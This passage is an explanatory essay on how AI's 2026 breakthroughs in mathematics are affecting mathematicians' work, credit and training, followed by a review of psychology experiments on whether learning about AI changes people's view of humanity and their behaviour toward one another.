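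Go's institutions have fared worse than those of chess. Myongji University in Korea decided to close the world's first department of Go studies, citing its finances and declining interest in the game. But the number of players in Japan and Korea had been falling since long before machines overtook human players in 2016. Chess boomed after machines surpassed its players, while Go kept shrinking, so how many people play a game seems to depend mostly on things other than whether machines play it better.

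### Mathematics in 2026

In July 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices", as Howlett reports in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*. In May an OpenAI model had disproved a famous 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Earlier in July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's model Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, with a counterexample short enough to post on social media.

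On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. They proved that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down even when the fluid starts out flowing smoothly, at least if an outside force acts on it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) estimates that the computing cost 15 million dollars or more.

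A month later OpenAI released 372 results at once. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, calls that day one of the biggest in mathematical history. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no efficient method can get even slightly closer to the best answer than a known technique does.

Then, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem,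 one that needs no outside force. Williams points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that this would have been huge news by itself.

Four days later, OpenAI settled how quickly the work of multiplying two large matrices must grow with their size, which researchers had been asking since the late 1960s. The exponent of that growth is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes his dinner guests with their phones out, waiting for the companies to upload the next paper.

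In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counts solutions to problems on Wikipedia's list of famous open problems. She finds about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them made with AI, and 13 in 2026, all made with AI.

### Who gets to prove the theorems

Mathematicians have lost much of their part in producing new results, even as the number of results has grown. Aaronson expects that if he ever proves another theorem, it will be for enjoyment or edification, because nobody will need him to. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. In late November Yupan Liu, with help from AI, settled a question about how many messages a certain kind of quantum proof requires. Aaronson writes that this would have been among the top results in the field a year earlier,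 but now he had to remind himself that it had happened.

Chess players can always start a new game, but once anyone has proved a theorem, nobody else can be the first to prove it. In a statement that Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, even Alpöge said it was natural to feel the proof as an end, in his case "a loss of a principal guiding light", though he believed it was also the dawn of something far greater.

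Mathematicians also can't ban computers the way chess organisers do. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release, complaining that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replies that mathematical problems are open to anyone, and that nobody could enforce a ban when anyone with a subscription will soon have the same capabilities. He seems right on both points. Chess players can exclude machines because their games test which player is better, whereas a theorem is equally true whoever proves it.

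*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes a 2014 book in which the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg offered some reassurance. Whenever computers take over part of mathematics, he wrote, mathematicians reclassify it as "computation" and stay just ahead, "like action heroes outracing a fireball". That worked while computers were taking over one kind of calculation at a time. It is harder to see what mathematicians should move on to when AI settles questions in algebra, number theory and fluid dynamics within a few months.

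Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect society to still need people who formulate problems and decide which ones matter, though they admit that AI may eventually do this better too.

### Proofs that nobody has read

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines long, and Alpöge estimates that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. To certify it, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly, compiles, proves exactly that statement, and passes several independent checking programs. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that such checks do not explain the proof. Pagel thinks it almost certainly contains new links between branches of mathematics, but no one knows where they are.

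Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years. They have made a start. Within two days, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had written a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. According to his web page, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the guide reduces the problem to thirteen simpler-looking statements, none of which it proves outright. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's paper on the Unique Games Conjecture impossible to read without AI. She told Aaronson that its central construction was "some alien craziness", but that there was a lot to learn from the aliens.

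Go players were in a similar position after AlphaGo, and they learned from moves that nobody had explained to them. But a Go player can quickly try out a strange move and see what happens, while a mathematician has to follow a proof to learn from it.

So far this is a gap between what people know to be true and what they understand, and nobody has lost understanding they once had. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who attended a meeting on the subject at OpenAI in August, fears that people will. He said that there might be no more high-quality research and that human expertise in mathematics might be "totally lost" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

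The mathematicians whom Avigad (2026) describes in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* seem less afraid of losing their jobs than of losing the experience of thinking, such as being lost in a problem in the shower or at a blackboard. It is hard to keep struggling with a question when ChatGPT can answer it in seconds. This worry is also about understanding, because mathematicians come to understand things through that struggle. The struggle is one of the internal goods of their practice, and a published proof cannot supply it.

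Avigad himself is hopeful. He objects to the assumption that AI's role in mathematics is simply to prove people's theorems for them, and he points out that mathematicians have feared for their subject before. In 1964 the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel, disgusted by the new abstract style, compared one of its leading figures to a pig rooting up a beautiful garden and feared that mathematics would die out before the end of the century. Mathematics flourished instead, and most mathematicians today would find his complaint strange.

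This precedent shows that a practice can survive a drastic change in its standards. However, the people who developed the abstract style understood it and taught it to students. Siegel disliked the style, but he never had to wonder whether his younger colleagues understood it.

### Jobs, credit and training

Two days after the September announcement, the mathematician Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, told an audience at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that "might not even exist". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that the audience responded with anger and frustration.

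Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, explains how AI could destroy the mathematical profession but barely affect mathematics itself. He distinguishes official mathematics, in which people derive theorems from axioms, from a "secret" mathematics of intuitions and mental techniques. Mathematicians depend on the secret kind, but they give the best jobs to whoever proved the hardest theorems. One of Bessis's own best theorems was easy to prove once he had found the right definitions, and the hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true. He never submitted the paper containing it to a journal, and he made his name with another paper that used one of the definitions to solve a classical problem. If machines prove the theorems, this system of rewards collapses, but the work he values most remains to be done.

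Bessis wrote this in April, and the October results make it look less secure. Moshkovitz reports that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture uses a completely new kind of code, so AI can invent concepts as well as derive theorems from them. Her reaction suggests that this concept did not make the subject clearer to people, and it remains an open question whether AI can invent ones that do. Even so, a division of labour in which machines prove theorems and people define concepts may not be permanent.

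Etingof and Gerovitch, both at MIT, want to replace the rewards that Bessis describes. They call the present system an "ownership culture", centred on who proved what first. Since AI can now produce a decent result within an hour, a list of papers no longer shows how good a mathematician is. They propose that departments rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring, which reveal whether someone understands the subject.

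A dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem, summarised in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison 2026), shows how badly mathematicians' customs for sharing credit work when companies are racing for prestige. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related questions for almost a year, using models from both OpenAI and Alpöge's employer, and had a breakthrough in mid-August. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that Millennium problems had been solved. It set its agents to work and had a solution about 88 hours after launching the first of them. OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write up its own result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. According to *Mathematicians need to act*, mathematicians treat their work as "carefully-attributed collective property" and usually list authors in alphabetical order, a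 custom that depends on people trusting one another to be fair about small shares of credit.

Training may suffer too. Students become mathematicians by trying to solve problems, mostly failing, and building intuition. *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* observes that AI is making this step unimaginably faster. A department could do what Gukesh's trainer did and keep students away from AI until they were strong. But Gukesh knew his opponents would have no computer at the board, whereas a mathematics student who works unaided has to compete for jobs with others who use AI.

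Etingof and Gerovitch give several reasons to expect jobs to remain. Students kept attending lectures after excellent ones appeared online, and donors have endowed many posts that universities can't easily convert to other uses. They add that society has long supported pure mathematics for the sake of knowledge. These are good reasons to expect some posts to survive, but an endowment can pay a professor's salary long after people stop expecting the professor to discover anything. And a government that pays for knowledge may not care whether a person or a machine finds it.

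Calculation is a closer precedent than chess, because people needed the results, whereas the money in chess comes from people who want to watch humans play or to play better themselves. Observatories, insurers and armies once employed large numbers of people, known as computers, to do arithmetic. The occupation disappeared when electronic machines did the work more cheaply. A few enthusiasts still calculate in their heads for pleasure, and they have held a world cup since 2004.

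Mathematics could also survive as a pastime after machines displace it as a profession, but it might not draw crowds as chess does. Anyone can enjoy a game of chess within a day of learning the rules, but reaching the edge of mathematical research takes years, and most people could not afford to study that long without some prospect of a job.

### Dethroned

In September Aaronson wrote that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth". Quanta Magazine quoted the line in its account of mathematicians' grief, confusion and fear. In October his nine-year-old son told Moshkovitz that a robot had solved the problem she had worked on for her whole career.

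Some reactions are mixed. Miek Messerschmidt of the University of the Witwatersrand told Coda Story that when Claude solved a problem that had stumped him, he was disconcerted that it took only half an hour, but also relieved that he could stop pursuing a dead end. *Math after AI* (2026) expresses both excitement and grief. Moshkovitz could at least take comfort in having been right that the conjecture was true when many colleagues doubted it.

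Lee Sedol ended his career because of a wounded self-image, but Go continued because younger players wanted his place. Chess players recovered by deciding that chess is worthwhile even if a machine plays it better. Mathematicians may find this harder. *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* argues that people are social animals who care about status and being useful. Grandmasters were never useful in that sense, so they had no usefulness to lose, but a mathematician might have hoped to discover something that others would otherwise have gone without.

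Lost pride also does more damage if it discourages newcomers. Etingof and Gerovitch report that some young people are already having second thoughts about going into mathematics. Aaronson no longer knows what to tell his graduate students about their careers. His thirteen-year-old daughter joked in September that she had maybe two more weeks to become a mathematician.

### What would count as the end of mathematics

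A practice has ended when nobody can do it well enough to judge it and teach it. By this test, mathematics was in no danger in late 2026. People had written the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis and could tell whether it was the right one. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, so somebody was still attempting the hardest problems by hand. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft within hours.

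If mathematicians became gloomy, or proved fewer theorems before machines did, that would not show that the practice of mathematics was ending. The number of professors could overstate or understate how well the practice was surviving, since tenure and endowments can preserve posts that no longer involve mathematics, and people can do mathematics without a post.

Better evidence would come from students. Universities could record how many people begin doctorates in mathematics, how many finish, and how they perform without AI on the examinations students sat in 2020. Most of those who decide whether to begin a doctorate after the events of 2026 will not finish until the 2030s. Another measure is how long it takes before someone can explain a machine's proof at a blackboard and answer questions about it unaided. A long delay would be unsurprising for 250,000 pages. If the delay kept growing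 for short proofs as well, people would be losing the ability to follow mathematics and becoming dependent on machines, as a bank risks doing when its loan officers stop judging applications.

Quanta Magazine quotes a warning that unless mathematicians adapt, "there's just no more math in 50 years." In about 50 years, most mathematicians who trained before 2026 will have died. Until then, they could keep seminars and journals running even if no one new joined them.

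## Whether a changed picture of human beings changes how people behave

Mathematicians can grieve over their lost place in the world and still treat their students as well as before. But Weizenbaum and Vallor feared that people who see themselves as machines would stop treating one another as responsible, and Habermas predicted that designed children would find it harder to see themselves as anyone's equal. These are partly predictions about behaviour, so psychologists can test them. Psychologists have shown that learning about AI can change people's picture of human beings, at least for a few minutes, but they have had much less success in showing that this change affects how people act.

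### What people now think is distinctively human

Stanford researchers Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people discussing AlphaGo's victories tended to turn to what AI still couldn't do, and wondered whether people were changing their idea of what it takes to be human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they tested this.

Santoro and Monin listed twenty human attributes. Ten were things that AI can also do, such as using logic, remembering and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. About 800 people read an article about either progress in AI or the remarkable abilities of trees, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential, which Santoro and Monin call the AI Effect. The effect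 appeared again when they told people only that AI was improving. Their five studies had 5,111 participants in all.

People who read about clever machines did not downgrade the attributes that humans share with AI, although the researchers had also expected this. These readers still thought logic was as central to human nature as before. *Artefacts of Change* (2025) suggests that humanlike robots may lead people to search for new traits that set them apart, or to see themselves more mechanistically. The AI Effect is evidence of such a search, but it doesn't support the fear that news about AI makes people think of themselves as machines.

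The experiments in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025), with 920 participants, had a different result. In the first, 240 people were split into three groups. One read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency (the capacity to think, plan and act), another read that robots had very little of it, and the third read nothing. They then rated abilities such as planning and communication on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.65 among those who read about capable robots and 5.20 among those who read about limited ones. The gap was 0.59 as measured by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

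This finding may be compatible with Santoro and Monin's, because the experiments asked different questions. Santoro and Monin asked how essential an attribute is to being human, while the later experiments asked whether it is more essential for robots (1 on the scale) or for humans (7). Someone who has just learned that robots plan well might answer closer to the middle because planning now seems essential to robots too, without thinking it any less essential to people. A second experiment, with 350 people, repeated the result for agency and found no reliable change in the importance of feelings and desires.

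Survey answers also suggest that people distinguish themselves from machines by their capacity to feel. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, including animals, objects and AI systems. They rated AI systems as having more agency than inanimate objects but less than ants, and thought ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They were more willing to think that an AI could do right or wrong, and a self-driving Tesla scored highest among the AI systems on this measure. Ratings of agency may have risen since then, as AI agents have improved. But if people mostly rely on the capacity to feel, a program that seemed to suffer could unsettle their view of themselves more than one that proved the Riemann hypothesis.

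Some people also defend creativity as uniquely human. In the four experiments of *Defending humankind*, with 1,708 participants, people liked the same artwork less, found it less creative and felt less awe when it was labelled as made by AI. The bias was stronger among those who believed that only humans can be creative. *Defending humankind* interprets the bias as a defence of human uniqueness, which is plausible, but some of it could come from the reasonable view that a work's history is part of its value. The townspeople who treasured their choir because it sang at their grandparents' funerals, for example, were valuing its history rather than defending human uniqueness.

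### Measuring a threat to identity

People can change their minds about what is distinctively human without feeling threatened. To measure this feeling, psychologists have borrowed questionnaires from research on prejudice between human groups. The questionnaires distinguish realistic threats, which concern jobs, resources and safety, from identity threats, which concern what makes the group distinctive.

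Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, measured realistic threat and identity threat with five statements each. One statement about realistic threat was that robots are "causing more job losses for humans", and one about identity threat was that advances in robotics are "challenging the very essence of what it means to be human". Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the five ratings for each kind of threat.

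The 311 participants, all in the United States, watched a four-minute documentary-style video with an interview of either an android built to look like its engineer or a small humanoid robot that nobody would mistake for a person. Some participants heard that the new robots could outperform humans at tennis, chess and other tasks, and others heard only that the robots could do these things. In the first group, participants who saw the android reported more identity threat than those who saw the small robot (4.56 against 3.65) and more realistic threat (4.88 against 4.25). In the second group, neither score differed reliably between the two robots.

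The two kinds of threat had a correlation of 0.65, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one, so they share about 42 per cent of their variation (0.65 squared). People who fear for their jobs often fear for human uniqueness too, and a study that measures only one fear may be detecting the other. The researchers still treat the two as distinct, which fits the difference between being harmed by a machine and being equalled by one.

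Robot autonomy seems to increase both realistic threats and threats to human identity. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans videos of robots that were described as either able to disregard human commands or able only to follow them. Those told that the robots could disregard commands felt more of both threats, disliked robots more and were more opposed to robotics research. Both threats helped to explain the opposition, but the realistic threat was often more strongly linked to it. That is unsurprising, since a machine that can ignore an order to stop is alarming whatever one thinks about human nature. The experiment therefore can't show how people would react to a robot that was just as autonomous but plainly safe.

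Mays (2024), in *Authentic impediments*, found that people's beliefs about robots, including whether robots threaten human identity, were among the strongest predictors of how much they feared robots. The robot's own traits had no significant effect. But someone who dislikes robots may agree with any unfavourable statement about them, so the belief could be a result of the fear. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* (2026), which reports six studies of whether people would work with AI, has a similar limitation. It measured the threat to uniqueness only after participants had stated their willingness, and it acknowledges that the result is only a correlation.

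The questionnaires also do not reliably distinguish alarm from observation. A philosopher who welcomes AI could strongly agree that it challenges the essence of what it means to be human, and she would get the same score as someone who is deeply worried about it.

### When machines seem to have feelings

The best experimental evidence that AI can make people treat one another worse comes from *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024). Their explanation builds on the well-known finding that people who think about one politician caught in a scandal trust politicians in general less, because the example changes their idea of the whole category. Kim and McGill propose that a machine that seems to have emotions can change people's idea of human beings in the same way. In their account, people see such a machine as closer to human but still think it has less of a mind than a person does,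 so it lowers their view of people.

They ran five main experiments, and registered each in advance:

| Participants | What differed between groups | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | A robot danced or did parkour in a video | Support for harsh working conditions, from 1 to 7 | 3.04 after dancing, 2.64 after parkour |
| 451 | The same videos, with or without a claim that the robot had X-ray and infrared vision | Denial of human qualities to people in general, from 1 to 7 | Ordinary robot: 3.32 after dancing, 2.99 after parkour. Robot with special vision: 2.83 and 3.16 |
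| 651 | A description of an AI therapist, an AI that diagnoses illness or a program that analyses surveys | The same | 3.12, 2.92 and 2.86 |
| 280 | An article praised AI's emotional abilities or stressed their limits | Choice of an Amazon gift card over a Costco one, after reading about conditions in Amazon's warehouses | 65 per cent and 52 per cent |
| 331 | A virtual assistant adapted to customers' feelings or summarised their details | Donation of a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for customer service staff | 37 per cent and 50 per cent |

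The harsh conditions in the first experiment included replacing factory workers' meals with shakes and housing workers in tiny capsule rooms. The effect in that experiment was *d* = 0.38, which means that a randomly chosen viewer of the dancing robot would be more supportive of such conditions than a randomly chosen viewer of the parkour robot about 61 times in 100. If the videos made no difference, the figure would be 50.

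The experiment with special vision matters most for explaining the effect. Participants who saw a dancing robot that could also see X-rays thought more highly of people than those who saw the ordinary dancing robot did. If people thought less of human beings because a machine had outdone them, the robot with the extra ability should have lowered their opinion further. Kim and McGill conclude that this robot had become too strange to serve as an example of anything human, so people contrasted human beings with it.

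Intelligence alone did not have the effect either. Participants thought the diagnostic AI could reason better than the survey program, but reading about it did not raise their scores for denying people's humanity. Only reading about the AI therapist did. This result fits poorly with Vallor's worry about machines that excel at completing tasks, but it gives some support to Weizenbaum's distrust of computer psychotherapy.

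The effects were small. In the gift card experiment, participants rated an average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully mature human being). The average rating was 83 among those who read the article stressing AI's limits and 78 among those who read the one praising its emotional abilities. The ratings for AI were 27 and 41. Both groups still saw a wide gap between humans and machines, and few participants can have concluded that a person is nothing more than a chatbot.

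The results on the two measures that involved real money also have other possible explanations. Amazon is a technology company, so an enthusiastic article about AI may have made its gift card more attractive. People who read that an assistant could handle customers' emotions may have thought its human colleagues had an easier job and needed less support. Several results would also have been fairly likely to miss statistical significance if the researchers had repeated the experiments with the same number of people. Kim and McGill write only that brief exposure changed attitudes and behaviour "at least transiently".

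*Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports a similar pattern across four studies. People who tended to see human qualities in objects also tended to deny them to other people, and those who used humanlike devices did more of both. These are correlations, so the devices may not have caused either tendency. Lonely people, for example, might both talk to their devices and think poorly of their neighbours.

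### Robots as a common rival

The psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray reported a more hopeful effect in 2020. They argued that robots can make the differences among people seem smaller, because a foreigner or a member of another religion is plainly a fellow human being when compared with a machine. In their experiments, people who first thought about robot workers showed less prejudice towards other groups, and in an economic simulation they paid members of different groups more equally.

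On this account, people behave better when they have a sharper sense of what humans have in common. The account also fits the experiment in which the robot with X-ray vision raised people's opinion of humanity. Kim and McGill's machines had harmful effects when they seemed humanlike, whereas Jackson's robots had good effects because they seemed different from humans. A company that wants its customers to treat its staff well might therefore do better with a chatbot that is obviously a machine.

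But later research suggests that robots can also set people against one another. *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) reports two analyses of European surveys, a smaller survey and five experiments. In one experiment, 400 people saw news pages adapted from Jackson and his colleagues' work. Those who saw the more threatening version became less inclined to help outsiders, but no less inclined to help members of their own group. In another, 161 people could write letters of encouragement to someone in need, and a threat from robots made them less helpful.

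The survey evidence is weaker than its sample size suggests. Among 27,901 Europeans, those who saw robots as more threatening tended to live in countries where fewer people give to charity or help strangers. But generosity was measured only at the national level, where its correlation with income was 0.81. Xu and colleagues controlled for income, but national figures can't show whether the people who felt more threatened were themselves less generous.

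The psychologist Adam Waytz and colleagues have linked fear of automation to hostility towards immigrants. In their research, described in Esade's *The invisible shift*, people who imagined a robot taking their job were more likely to say that immigrant workers should lose their jobs first. The researchers attribute this to a belief that local people must lose if technology or outsiders gain.

Whether robots unite or divide people may therefore depend on whether people see them as a different kind of thing or as competitors for scarce work. If competition is the cause, the harm comes mostly from economic fear, and a government could reduce it by protecting incomes, without changing anyone's view of human nature. To isolate the effect of a changed self-conception, researchers would need to describe to participants an impressive machine that clearly posed no danger to anyone's job or safety.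 Kim and McGill came closest, since they found no sign that perceived threat explained their results.

### What happened to the free will experiments

Research on free will is a useful comparison because psychologists also tried to change people's picture of human beings and then watched how those people behaved. Someone could think that people are machines with free will, so believing in free will is not the opposite of seeing people as machines. But psychologists have spent much longer checking the research on free will than the research on AI.

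In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler had people read one of two passages from Francis Crick's book *The Astonishing Hypothesis*. One argued that free will is an illusion, and the other did not mention free will. Those who read the first passage believed less in free will afterwards and cheated more on a test. Other experimenters then reported that texts denying free will made people more aggressive, more prejudiced and less helpful. Some effects were arguably improvements, such as a weaker desire to punish wrongdoers for revenge.

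Not every result pointed to worse behaviour. In *The Influence of (Dis)belief in Free Will on Immoral Behavior* (2017), Caspar, Vuillaume and colleagues let participants give another person an electric shock in return for a little money. Those who had read that human beings are only bundles of neurons governed by biology gave fewer shocks. In this experiment, disbelief in free will seemed to make people kinder, although Smilansky and other philosophers had warned that it would undermine morality.

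Other laboratories later failed to repeat several of the main findings. *Many Labs 5* repeated the original cheating experiment with 621 participants to test whether earlier replications had failed because the text was difficult and the questionnaire poor. Giving some participants an easier text and better questions made no difference. The effect on cheating was *d* = 0.076 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.082 to 0.22), so the data are compatible with no effect or a small one. The texts did not reliably change belief in free will either, so the experiment could not show what such a change would do. But participants who reported less belief in free will to begin with were no more likely to cheat.

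Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Journals tend to prefer positive results, so analysing only published experiments can make an effect look larger than it is. Overall, the texts and videos shown to participants weakened belief in free will and strengthened belief in determinism, the view that past events and the laws of nature allow only one future. But the researchers, including Schooler, who had helped start this line of research, found no evidence that these changes in belief affected behaviour. Nautilus described the effect on people's ideas as "small and temporary".

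A small change in belief could still affect behaviour too little for such experiments to detect. If a text lowered belief in free will by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of belief changed honesty by 0.2 standard deviations, the text would change honesty by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that, an experimenter would need about 4,400 people in each group, many times more than *Many Labs 5* had. The failed replications are therefore strong evidence against a dramatic effect from reading a few pages of Crick, but only weak evidence against a slow effect from living for decades among people who deny free will.

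The belief may also matter less than philosophers assumed. Genschow and colleagues point out that many ordinary people are compatibilists, who think that people could be free even if determinism were true. Such a person can accept that neurons cause every choice and still blame a friend for lying. A different belief may also be the one that predicts good conduct. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will*, a replication of an early study of helping, found that the best predictor was belief in dualism, roughly the view that the mind is something more than the body. Believing in dualism is closer to rejecting the picture of humans as machines, but the finding is a correlation, and religious upbringing could explain both the belief and the helping.

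The AI experiments are at about the stage that free will research had reached before the large replications. Kim and McGill improved on the work of 2008 by registering their studies in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. But a few experiments by one team, with mostly modest effects, are not enough to show that emotional chatbots are making people cruel. Another laboratory would first need to repeat the gift card and donation experiments with several times as many people.

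### From minutes to generations

Nearly all these experiments measured people's answers or choices soon after they read a text or watched a video. They are evidence that reading or watching such material can shift what people emphasise about being human, and may slightly change how they treat strangers. They can't show whether the shift lasts until the next day.

Longer exposure could strengthen such effects or weaken them. Someone who talks to an affectionate chatbot every evening for ten years has far more exposure than someone who reads one paragraph about an AI therapist, but she also has ten years to notice how the chatbot differs from her friends. Santoro and Monin, writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, ask whether people will get used to AI's advances and stop revising their idea of what is human. Monin told Simmons in 2023 that the effect was probably already happening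 on a much larger scale outside the laboratory, but he was guessing.

It has also become harder to find people whom AI has not affected. When an experimenter now gives half the participants an article about AI and the other half an article about trees, nearly everyone in both groups has already heard about AI, and many use it daily. The experiment measures only the effect of one more article, so it could find almost no difference between the groups even if AI had already changed their society a great deal.

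Cultures also change through institutions, which experiments on individuals leave out. Reading one description of multiple personality for five minutes would have changed very few of the patients Hacking studied. Similarly, the machine picture might have little effect on a person who reads about it alone but a large one once schools, courts and employers had reorganised around it. It might also have no effect. Sharp's prediction about the steel axes seemed reasonable too, but it did not hold up when someone went back to check.

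Researchers could learn more by following the same people for several years, recording how much they use AI, what they believe about human beings and how they treat others. If changes in belief regularly came before changes in conduct, that would be better evidence than an experiment lasting one afternoon. To study differences between generations, they would also need to compare people born at different times when each group was the same age. People born in 2020 will not turn thirty until 2050, and comparing them with the thirty-year-olds of the 2020s will require good records of what the earlier group believed and how they behaved.
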